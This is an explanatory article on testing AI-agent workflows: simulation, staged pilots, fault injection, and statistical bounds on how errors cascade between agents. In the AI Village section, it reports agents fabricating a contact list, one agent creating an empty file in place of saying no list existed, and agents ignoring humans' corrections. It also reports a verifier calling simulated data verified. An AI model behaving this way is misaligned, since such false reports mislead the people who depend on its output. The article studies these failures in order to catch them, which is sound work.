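# Simulation and staged pilots for finding how errors spread in AI-operated systems

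## How errors spread through AI-run work, and the stages of testing

Simulation and staged pilots test a business process that AI agents operate before it reaches all of its customers. A *simulation* runs the real agents in an artificial environment with modelled customers, tools or records. A *pilot* is real use with extra supervision and limits on customers, permissions, money or time. Both can find mistakes that look trivial where they occur but cause damage several steps later.

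### Agents, handoffs and traces

An agent is a large language model (a program that generates text) together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the research body Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query or a booking form, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done.

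In an AI-operated workflow, agents do most of the steps. At an insurer, one agent might read incoming claims and pull out the policy number, date and amount. A second agent might then assess the claim, a clerk approve payments above some limit, and a third agent write to the customer. A *handoff* is the point at which one agent, program or person passes work to the next. Some handoffs carry free text and others use a form with fixed fields, where a missing item is easier to spot. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. Anyone reconstructing a failure has to work from traces.

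Elaborate networks of agents are more common in research papers than in business. Reid and colleagues concluded from talks with companies that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. Where customer-facing systems did use several agents, a router agent typically sent each query once to a specialist, with the original context attached, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. But an earlier report by the same group, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), points out that chains of error can occur even in fixed pipelines of model calls, which follow a set plan and so do not count as agents.

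### One misread figure

The 2025 report illustrates the problem with a hypothetical manufacturer whose supply chain runs on four agents. It does not estimate how likely this scenario is.

1. The forecasting agent predicts seasonal trends and reads complex market indicators well. Going through a fourth-quarter sales report, it misreads a bar chart and takes "10.5K units" for "105K units" on a key product line.
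2. The procurement agent calculates materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders, paying a premium for fast delivery.
3. The production planning agent receives the forecast and also the confirmation that materials are coming. It rebuilds the factory schedule, moves workers off other product lines and books overtime.
4. The logistics agent reserves an entire fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space in three states.

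By the time the managers notice, the company has spent millions on surplus materials, its factory has fallen behind on other profitable goods, and it is bound by freight contracts it cannot fulfill.

The misread chart is the *seed error*, the first mistake, which causes the later ones. The *propagation path* is the sequence of steps, messages and records through which an error travels from its source to an outcome. Here it runs from the chart through the forecast, the purchase orders and the factory schedule to the freight contracts. The whole event is a *cascade*, a failure in which one error causes further errors in later steps, agents or systems. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a narrower notion, in which agents keep reusing a single falsehood until the group settles on it. It counts the system as failed once the falsehood's coverage of the group stays above a set threshold for several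 rounds. The manufacturer's agents never discuss anything, so the broader sense fits business processes better.

The misreading is also a *silent failure*, a wrong result that raises no error message and looks like a success. A blank field would probably have stopped the procurement software, but 105,000 is a valid number, so every order goes through and every tool reports that it worked. The supplier then correctly confirms that materials for 105,000 units are on their way. From the third step onwards, this confirmation gives the planning agent what looks like independent support for the forecast, although both come from the same chart.

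Something similar has happened in practice, at lower stakes. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. According to the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look the list up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of objecting that there was no list. Agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The error spread partly through a stored file, so a tester who looked only at messages between agents would have missed that part of its path.

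### Why testing each agent alone misses the path

Suppose the manufacturer had tested its agents one at a time. The procurement agent would pass, because ordering materials for 105,000 units is the right response to a forecast of 105,000 units. The planning and logistics agents would pass in the same way. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake, and a test of its chart reading would measure how often it makes one. An error rate of, say, one chart in 500 may look acceptable, but it doesn't show how much damage a single misreading does three handoffs later. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) identifies the same problem in tests of factual accuracy, which usually judge one response in isolation and don't measure how an error grows, shrinks or disappears as other agents reuse the text.

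Component tests are still useful, and the 2025 report's plan for the supply chain begins with them. Testers would give the forecasting agent a wide variety of bar charts and number formats to find out which ones it misreads. They would check whether the procurement and planning agents flag a sudden tenfold jump in orders, and whether the logistics agent compares shipping volume with what the factory can physically produce. After these tests, they would run the whole system in isolation and deliberately introduce the "105K" error to see what follows, a technique called *fault injection*. They would measure the total cost of that one wrong cell in materials, overtime and freight. Finally, they would time how long a human supply chain manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart.

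Whether a seed error becomes a cascade depends on what happens at each handoff. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes how an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information, and how the layout of the workflow then determines which agents receive its response. A human buyer who saw an order ten times the usual size would quite likely call to check it, but Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 report, expect a language-model agent to accept the figure as valid and build on it.

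There are several reasons to think they are right, at least about many systems. One is that a later agent often lacks the document that would expose the mistake. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a four-agent pipeline that turned company filings into financial reports. The last agent, a reviewer, had no access to the filings and could check only whether the text was internally consistent. A separate model, also without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a growth rate and then a paragraph about supply disruptions. The pipeline covered one field and ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not carry over, but a newer model would also be handicapped without a source to check against.

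Besides lacking documents, agents also fail to act on contrary evidence that they do have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the traces of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the problem. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. The errors tended to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. Misread observations, the kind of error in the supply chain example, took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented information, though the 8.5 figure rests on only ten cases.

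These numbers are limited evidence because a language model did the annotation, with no human check on how well it agreed with people, and the tasks were question answering and programming in isolated environments. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake in time. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems for enterprise tasks, found that a failure at one handoff does not always reach the final outcome, because later steps in the workflow can still stop it.

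The 2026 Gradient Institute report adds two explanations about the design of the whole system. Often no agent has the job of comparing the final output with what the user originally wanted, which Reid and colleagues call the "task verification gap". Agents that share an underlying model also tend to share its blind spots, so a second agent may be a poor check on the first. Testers won't see either weakness if they examine one agent by itself.

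### The four stages

If errors come from how the parts of a system work together, testers have to run those parts together, but doing so with real customers and money can cause the damage they are trying to prevent. In 2025, Reid and colleagues proposed moving toward real use in four stages.

Testing begins with *simplified simulation*, in which small artificial scenarios give first clues about how the agents interact. *Sandboxed testing* follows, with realistic constraints or a calibrated copy of the working environment, completely isolated from the outside. The third stage is a *pilot*, and the last is *full deployment with monitoring*, which includes checks for known failures and channels, such as user feedback, that can reveal unknown ones.

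The stages are ordered to limit harm. No test before release can establish with confidence how a multi-agent system will behave, so some uncertainty has to be resolved in real use. Each failure is best found at the earliest stage that can produce it, while the consequences are contained and reversible. Exposure to harm should therefore rise only as evidence accumulates. The results of each stage should also agree with those of earlier stages, and a discrepancy is a reason to stop and investigate. Suppose the planning agent questions oversized orders nine times in ten in the sandbox but only half the time in the pilot. The pilot may have caused little harm so far, but something about the sandbox was wrong, so every other conclusion drawn from it is now in doubt.

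A clean result at an early stage is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents can respond differently to identical inputs, so testers have to repeat runs, and rare errors may still not appear. If agents misread one chart in 500 on average, a simulation of 100 charts will contain no misreadings about four times in five. The 2025 report therefore favors planted faults and deliberately hostile conditions over many repetitions of normal business for finding rare failures. A pilot isn't conclusive either, because the extra supervision can hide problems that emerge once it is reduced.

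The four stages are advice from experienced practitioners, and the 2025 report describes its methods as a toolkit rather than a prescription. The report leaves each organisation to decide how many clean runs justify moving from one stage to the next, based on how serious a failure would be for it.

Three other common methods fit among these stages. *Replay* means giving a new system recorded past work and examining how the system handles it, and it belongs with sandboxed testing. *Shadow mode* means running a new system on live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them, which puts it between the sandbox and the pilot. A *canary release* is a pilot that sends a small share of live traffic to the new version, with a rule for withdrawing that version.

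### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The ladder sorts tests by how much harm they can do. Tests also differ in whether the system's actions change what it sees next, which they do in a *closed-loop test* but not in an *open-loop test*.

| Method | Where the inputs come from | What the system's actions affect | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Written by testers | Nothing | Open |
| Replay | Records of past work | Nothing | Open |
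| Shadow mode | Live work | Nothing | Open |
| Simulation or interactive sandbox | A modelled environment | The modelled environment | Closed |
| Pilot or canary release | Live work | A limited part of the real world | Closed |

In the supply chain example, suppose testers replay last year's records and the forecasting agent produces its mistaken forecast of 105,000 units. The testers can see the error, but the next document in the archive is the supplier's confirmation of last year's real order, for 10,500 units' worth of materials. The planning agent may notice that the confirmation contradicts the forecast and stop, which would make the system look safer than it is. A replay can let the four agents pass work among themselves, but it can't show how the supplier would have answered the mistaken order. Shadow mode has the same gap, because the company's human buyers keep ordering the right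 amount and the next day's inputs reflect their decisions.

A closed-loop simulation fills the gap by generating the other party's reply. The modelled supplier confirms the inflated order, the planning agent acts on the confirmation, and the error can spread as far as it would go. Reid and colleagues regard simulation as the main tool for testing before release because an agent's actions depend on its accumulated history, and single prompts cannot feasibly cover the possible histories. Where the other party is a customer, the stand-in is often a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer. The error's path then depends on how the stand-in behaves. A real supplier might have phoned to ask whether the extra zero was a mistake, and the simulated cascade would then never occur in the business. Real customers may also do things that no simulator does. A test result's *external validity*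 is how far it holds in real use.

So we need to ask separately whether a test reveals the path by which an error spreads and whether that path occurs in real use.

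## What mathematical models say about spread and detection

Whether testers find a cascade before customers do depends on how often a seed error survives the later steps and how many runs it takes to see one that does. Short formulas for both help in planning a test, but AI-run workflows often violate their assumptions.

### The chain rule

If a workflow has five steps that are each right 98% of the time, and the final output is right only when all five steps are, the chance of a correct output is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. Nearly one output in ten is therefore wrong. For N steps with an error rate of ε each, the chance of a correct output is (1 − ε)^N, which is the chain rule of reliability.

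Long chains of steps produce far fewer correct outputs than short ones. If each step is right 99% of the time, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the share of correct outputs at 90.4% after ten steps, 36.6% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000.

The formula assumes that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is right if and only if every step was right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states both assumptions formally.

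If errors at different steps aren't independent, the chain rule can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose all the errors come from the same 2% of documents, such as bad scans that confuse every agent. Then 98% of outputs are right, and the rule was too pessimistic. It can be too optimistic because testers usually measure a step's error rate on clean inputs, and an agent may do worse with a muddled message from another agent. Some failures also don't come from any single step. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and describes a substation as "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge causes a worse blackout. Each agent used the word correctly for its own field, so testing either one alone would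 probably reveal no error.

### When later steps catch errors

The chain rule also leaves out correction. Suppose that each step, before doing its own work, has a probability c of catching and repairing an error in what it received. Let wₖ be the share of runs that are wrong after step k. An old error gets past step k's check in (1 − c)wₖ₋₁ of the runs. In the rest, the step starts from correct material and spoils it with probability ε. So

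wₖ = (1 − c)wₖ₋₁ + ε[1 − (1 − c)wₖ₋₁], with w₀ = 0.

With an error rate of 2% per step, the formula gives these shares of wrong work:

| After step | No correction (c = 0) | Half of errors caught at each step (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 3.9% |

Without correction, the share of wrong work climbs towards 100%, but with correction it levels off at ε / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − c)], here 3.9%, because the checks soon remove old errors as fast as the steps add new ones. Even a mediocre check therefore greatly reduces errors in a long workflow. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an extreme case, a task so long that, by the chain rule, success without correction would have been practically impossible. The system cut the task into the smallest possible subtasks and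 corrected errors at each one, but few business processes can be divided so neatly.

The value of c is hard to know. It has to include repair as well as detection, and an error can be detected without being repaired. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation in 31%, but no response removed the error. Because all of these runs failed, they can't be used to estimate c, but they show that counting warnings in the traces would overstate it.

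Checks can also introduce errors. If each check wrongly "corrects" 1% of the good work it sees, the share of wrong outputs after five steps rises from 3.8% to about 5.5%. A stricter checker catches more errors but raises more false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured this trade-off for models reviewing chains of reasoning, some with a step left out. The reviewers detected 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, at the same false-alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the reviewers then also flagged half of the sound chains. The prompt made much less difference to the detection of contradictions and invented facts. So the value of c in a workflow depends on both the kind of error and how the checker is prompted.

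The catch rate c can also change when the company upgrades its model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. Weak writers made surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, which were easy to reject. Stronger writers made fewer of these. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate per step from 2% to 1%, but the remaining errors are subtler and c drops from 0.5 to 0.25. After five steps, 3.0% of outputs are wrong, compared with 3.8% before the upgrade. In a very long workflow, the share levels off at 3.9% with either model. These values of c are invented, but they show why testers should measure the catch rate again after an upgrade.

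### Checks that share a blind spot

The table also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that each check is as likely to catch an error the previous one missed as it is to catch any other error. That assumption is doubtful if all the checks run on one model.

Suppose each step makes two kinds of error, each 1% of the time, and every check catches all errors of the first kind but none of the second. A new error still has a 50% chance of being caught, so testing one check in isolation would give c = 0.5. But after five steps 5.9% of outputs are wrong instead of 3.8%, and after fifty steps 40% are wrong, because errors of the second kind accumulate as if there were no checks.

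*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different developers. Using another vendor's model as the checker may therefore help less than one would hope.

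The same researchers had some models grade others by comparing the others' answers with their own. Each grader overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewing agent doesn't work in quite this way, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results are a reason not to assume that checks by different models are independent.

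A checker that approves many errors may be lax about all errors, not just its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, describes testing for this by having a model check answers already known to be wrong, without showing who wrote them, and comparing how often it accepts its own answers and those of other models. A company could run the same comparison with mistakes from its own traces before relying on a second agent as a safeguard.

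### How an error changes form

In the models described so far, the chance of catching an error is the same at every step. In the "hallucination snowball" model, which Singh and Pawar presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, that chance depends on the form the error has taken. An error passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative, and invisible. The model is a first-order Markov process, so the chance that an error escapes the next check depends only on its current state, not on how it got there.

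The paper's example is a report on Boeing. The first agent gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. A checker with the company's filing can catch this by looking up one number. The second agent turns the figure into a year-on-year increase of 8.3%. To test that, a checker has to look up the figures for both years and redo the division. The third agent writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" from supply disruptions. A checker can't compare that phrase with any number in the filing, and the phrase sounds like many true sentences about manufacturers. The fourth agent then approves the report as well reasoned.

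Singh and Pawar placed a gate at each of the three handoffs to measure the escape probabilities. Each gate was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Handoff | Form of the error | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second agent | Raw fact | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Second to third agent | Derived figure | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Third to fourth agent | Narrative | 10.7% | 89.3% |

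According to the model, about 10.6% of errors should survive all three gates, which is the product of the gates' escape probabilities (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). In the experiment, 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to false negatives from reformatted values, rounding and unit conversion.

A further problem, visible in the paper's own figures, is that the three gates mostly caught the same errors and missed the same ones. This is the blind-spot problem again, though the program contains no language model. If the gates had missed errors independently, at least one would have caught about 89% of them. Together they caught only 76.9%, and the second and third gates added just 1.5 percentage points to what the first had found. The product formula needs the second gate's success rate among errors that the first gate missed, but the width of the published confidence intervals suggests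 that the rates instead cover all 346 planted errors, including those the first gate had already found.

Errors survived in 58.4% of cases with a single check at the end and in 60.7% with no check. The end check could hardly have reduced the number of surviving errors, because it could only report them and no agent came after it to correct them. Singh and Pawar's conclusion from this comparison, that the timing of a check matters more than the method, therefore needs qualification. In a separate run of the pipeline, a similar number-matching program still recognised 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, so a final check that could send a report back for correction might do quite well.

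The narrower finding, that a check is easiest while the error is still a raw number next to its source, seems sound. The gates caught 76.9% of the errors, but the pipeline corrected only 54.0%. In about a third of the interventions, the gate suppressed the wrong number and the next agent left a gap instead of using the right one. In the recursion, c was therefore closer to 0.54 than to 0.77.

About 30 of the 346 errors became detectable at a later stage after both detection tools had missed them at an earlier one, contrary to the model's assumption that detectability can only be lost. The pipeline was a straight line of four agents handling free text, so its escape rates are weak evidence about workflows that branch or that pass figures along in fixed fields with a link to the source.

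### Predicting a workflow from its agents

Many workflows branch, and an agent may read reports from several other agents at once. *From Local Errors to System Failures* models such workflows with REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). REPA uses measurements of how strongly each agent passes errors on to calculate how the whole workflow will behave.

The measurement compares two runs in which the agents handle the same question under the same settings, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model, the observer, scores from 0 to 1 how much the content of each agent's input and output differs between the two runs. It does this for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task.

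The researchers use these scores to fit two maps for each agent. The *input map*, A, describes how changes in the source material and in earlier agents' messages combine into a change in what the agent reads. The *response map*, M, describes how a change in what the agent reads becomes a change in what it writes. Both maps are tables of numbers that can link one kind of error to another, so a factual mistake at the input may predict invented content at the output. To predict how a planted change spreads, the researchers then need only its size. They apply each agent's maps in workflow order and feed the predicted output of one agent into the next.

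One kind of error and three agents are enough to show the calculation, with invented numbers:

1. A planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.40. Its response is 0.9, so its output changes by 0.36.
2. The second agent also reads the original documents, which dilutes the error. Its input map is 0.8, so its input changes by 0.288. Its response is 0.5, and its output changes by 0.144.
3. The third agent reads only the second agent's report, so its input map is 1. It elaborates on what it reads and has a response of 1.5, so the final output changes by 0.216.

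The error has shrunk to 54% of its original size, as errors also do in some fault-injection experiments. If the third agent also reads the first agent's output, with a weight of 0.3, its input changes by 0.144 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.252 and the final output changes by 0.378, which is 75% more than without the extra connection. The extra connection also limits how much a better second agent can help. If the second agent's response falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the final output still changes by 0.205, because the direct connection alone contributes 0.162.

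The researchers tested REPA on three of Alibaba's Qwen models and six workflows, including a sequential chain, a debate, a vote and a hierarchy. The main test used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA ranked conditions by how much errors would spread, and its ranking had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted change and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. Evidently, the workflow's structure helps predict how errors spread beyond what can be predicted from the size of the planted error.

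REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, barely better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The same pattern appeared on ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark the researchers built from ten question-answering settings. The mean correlation was 0.81, ranging from 0.50 to 0.93, but the average error in size ranged from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49 in the worst setting. So testers can use REPA to decide which of several workflow designs to examine first, but not to determine whether the best one is good enough.

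In another test, the researchers disabled the first agent and checked whether REPA could identify it as the source of the failure. REPA found the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that flagged agents whose output had changed. An agent that produces nothing is easier to trace than one that produces a plausible wrong figure, but the comparison illustrates the benefit of subtracting what an agent inherited from other agents.

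In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that read the common input received the same false information. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. An error in a customer database that all the agents consult may therefore be far more dangerous than the same error in one message.

These results do not transfer directly to a business process. REPA predicts changes in content, and *From Local Errors to System Failures* states that its scores are not probabilities of failure. In the supply chain example, "105K" differs from "10.5K" by one decimal point, and a score of textual difference does not measure the millions of dollars in consequences. The maps are also linear, so doubling the planted error doubles the predicted effect. With real checks, larger errors often spread less, because a tenfold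 order may trigger an alarm while a 10% excess goes through. All the tasks were question answering, without the payments, bookings and stored records through which business errors spread. The observer used for the main predictions was also told about the planted error and instructed not to use it as evidence, so its scores may be tidier than a blind observer's.

### What a series of clean runs proves

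A model of spread may tell testers where to look, but they still have to decide how many runs are enough. Suppose they run the complete workflow n times and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

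At 95% confidence, twenty clean runs give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, so a workflow that ruins one order in seven could still pass a demonstration of twenty orders. Three hundred clean runs bring the bound down to 1%, and 3,000 to 0.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to programs trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 clean runs suffice for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same bound takes 59.

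Standard AI safety tests have the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts. The model would give no harmful answers on a well-known 313-prompt test 73% of the time. The largest test suite in that review had 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%. The limit also applies to live pilots, which may be quite small.

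Adding up tests of single agents may save a company effort, but it gives a weaker bound on the workflow's failure rate than testing the whole workflow. Suppose each of five agents passes 300 tests. Each agent's failure rate is then below 1% with 95% confidence, but the five rates could add up to 5%. Confidence in that total is also lower than 95%, because any of the five bounds might be wrong. To keep 95% confidence overall, each agent needs a bound with 99% confidence. That bound is 1.5%, and the total comes to 7.6%. Three hundred runs of the whole workflow without a failure would have given a bound of 1% with 95% confidence. Adding the bounds also works only if the workflow can't fail unless some agent fails in the way its own test measures, which isn't true in the substation example.

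More elaborate calculations can get more information from the intermediate steps, but they add assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives such bounds for agents attempting multi-step tasks. It presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation only as a conditional calculation, not as a claim about the systems themselves. A company that reports a bound to its managers could usefully present it the same way and list the assumptions it depends on.

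### Cases that resemble each other

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a simulation, because test cases tend to come in related groups. A hundred simulated customers may come from one template, or a hundred runs may repeat one task. If the agents handle one case in a group correctly, they will probably handle the others correctly too, so each additional case from that group adds less information.

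Survey statisticians' standard correction for this is to divide the actual number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective number, where m is the number of cases in each group. The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures how alike outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than those of any two cases) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 cases in ten groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 cases count as about 168. If all of them were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.8% rather than 0.3%. At a correlation of 1, they would count as ten cases and the bound would be 26%.

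The correction is derived for averages, so it is approximate for a series without failures. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a series in which every case has the same outcome. They have to take a value from earlier tests that had some failures, or from milder errors that did occur.

The remedy is to use more varied tasks. If the same 1,000 runs consist of 500 different tasks with two attempts each, they count as about 952 independent runs at a correlation of 0.05. Repeating tasks is still useful because agents can respond differently to identical inputs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses repeated attempts to estimate how often an agent succeeds at a given task, and the average over tasks to estimate how well it does the whole job. A hundred attempts at one task give an excellent estimate of the agent's success rate on that task but almost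 no information about how well it does the whole job.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Suppose an agent misreads one chart in 500, and 30% of the misreadings reach a customer. A misreading then reaches a customer in 0.06% of runs, or about one in 1,700. Testers would need about 5,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If they plant a misread chart in every run, they need only nine.

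Planting errors lets testers measure how often an error spreads, but not how often it occurs. To estimate the overall failure rate, they have to multiply the two rates. For example, if a component misreads 4 of 2,000 charts and a planted misreading cascades in 30 of 100 runs, the estimate is 0.2% × 30% = 0.06%. This holds only if planted errors spread like natural ones. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the wrong dollar amounts were off by 15% to 40%. They expect their gates to catch errors under 5% less often, and these smaller errors may be more common in practice. If they are, a test that plants conspicuous errors would make the workflow look safer than it is.

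A related method, stratified sampling, lets errors arise naturally but includes more of the difficult cases. Suppose 1% of a company's documents are scans with unusual number formats. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about ten of these scans. The testers instead take 500 of them and 500 routine documents, and find 25 failures among the scans and one among the routine documents.

The raw failure rate is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%, but that rate would apply only to a company where half of all documents are odd scans. To correct the bias, testers weight each group's failure rate by its share of real work: 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.25%, about a tenth of the raw figure. Most of this estimate comes from a single failure among the routine documents. Without it, the corrected rate would have been 0.05%. Testers learn a lot about difficult cases this way, but the overall rate now depends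 heavily on only 500 routine documents, and with one failure in 500, the true routine rate could be nearly 1%.

The weights have to come from real records. If odd scans made up 3% of the work, the corrected rate would be 0.34%. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of case the testers never thought to include, because it had no chance of being picked.

### The safety factor

All these bounds describe the failure rate in simulation. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues propose estimating the rate in deployment by multiplying the simulated rate by a *safety factor*, n. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a simulation of something complex. If 2% of simulated orders go wrong and the factor is 3, the company should plan for 6% in deployment.

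The proposal makes people write down how far they trust their simulation. But it doesn't work after a test without failures, which is when a company is most likely to use it, because zero multiplied by any margin is still zero. The margin has to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. After 300 clean runs, that bound is 1%, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3%. After 20 clean runs, the same margin gives about 42%, because 20 runs provide little evidence. The upper bound is also needed when there are only a few failures. Two failures in 300 runs are an observed rate of 0.7%, but the upper bound is about 2.1%, and tripling it gives 6.3%.

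The report gives no method for choosing the margin beyond matching it to one's confidence in the simulation. A company that has run simulations before could compare their results with what happened later. If the simulated failure rate was 1% and the pilot's was 2.5%, a factor of 2.5 is a starting point, though a single comparison is weak evidence and the gap may be larger for the next workflow.

A multiplier also can't account for a failure that the simulation is unable to produce. Suppose partial deliveries confuse the planning agent, but the simulated supplier never sends one. Thirty thousand clean runs would bring the upper bound down to 0.01%, and a margin of 10 would raise it only to 0.1%. But those runs contain no information about partial deliveries, so adding more would lower the bound without reducing the risk that partial deliveries pose to the business.

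Testers can account for cases missing from the simulation by assuming that all of them go wrong. If the company's records show that 2% of deliveries are partial, and the bound with its margin is 3% for everything else, the overall limit is 0.98 × 3% + 2%, or about 4.9%. About 3 points of that come from cases the simulation covers, and the other 2 come from partial deliveries. More clean runs can reduce only the first part. To reduce the second, the testers have to add partial deliveries to the simulation or watch the agents handle real ones.

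## Experiments that inject faults and trace the result

REPA's predictions and the escape rates in the hallucination snowball model both depend on fault injection. In 2026, several groups used it on a much larger scale.

### One fault at a time

A fault-injection experiment has five steps:

1. The testers run the workflow on a task without any fault and record the trace.
2. They choose one fault and one place to put it, such as a wrong quantity in the forecasting agent's message to the procurement agent. Then they run the same task again with the same model, instructions, tools and settings.
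3. They check that the fault reached its target. A run may end before any agent sends the chosen message, and such a run contains no information about the fault.
4. They compare the two traces handoff by handoff. They look for the point where the traces first differ, the agents that adopted or corrected the error, and any change in the outcome.
5. They repeat both runs several times.

The last step matters because a single pair of runs can make a harmful fault look harmless, or even helpful. Suppose a workflow succeeds in 80% of clean runs and 60% of runs with the fault. If the testers make one run of each kind, there is a 32% chance that only the clean run succeeds, a 12% chance that only the faulty run succeeds, and a 56% chance that both runs end the same way.

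Traces are easier to compare if they all have the same structure. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present a tool for this, llmmas-otel, in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. Developers mark the phases, agent turns, messages, tool calls and model calls in their existing workflow, and the tool records each as an entry in the trace. It also labels the entry where an injected fault occurred, so testers can line up a faulty trace with a clean one.

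Seyedghorban and colleagues tried the tool on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They delayed one message by one second and ran 30 tasks five times each. The runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. They interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through later steps. But a one-second delay doesn't change the text that the next agent reads, and ChatDev's runs probably vary in length anyway. Comparing runs without the delay to one another would show how much of the 59 seconds is ordinary variation.

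Engineers were injecting faults into hardware and software long before AI agents existed. Doing so in live systems is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately caused failures to check that the company's service could withstand them.

### Where to put the fault

Testers can place faults wherever information enters or moves through the workflow. At each place, some faults announce themselves and others don't.

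| Place | Fault that announces itself | Fault that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model's provider returns a timeout error | The response contains an invented fact |
| Tool response | The tool returns an error message | The tool returns a wrong number in the right format |
| Message between agents | The message never arrives | The message arrives without one of its facts |
| Shared memory | The database refuses the connection | The database returns last month's record |

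llmmas-otel can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages. AgentChaos, a 2026 tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, concentrates on the model call and alters the responses that come back from the model, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also covers memory, by deleting parts of the conversation history, and the agents' own instructions, for example by giving one agent two conflicting roles.

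An agent that sees a crash has a reason to retry, use another tool or stop, but a well-formed wrong value gives it no reason to do any of these. *AgentCheck* (2026) compared the two kinds of fault by changing the responses that tools returned to five agent configurations. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 tests out of ten with four kinds of tool failure, and between 4.2 and 5.2 with four kinds of bad data. Ten tests per fault is a small number, but the two ranges are far apart.

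### Lost and damaged messages

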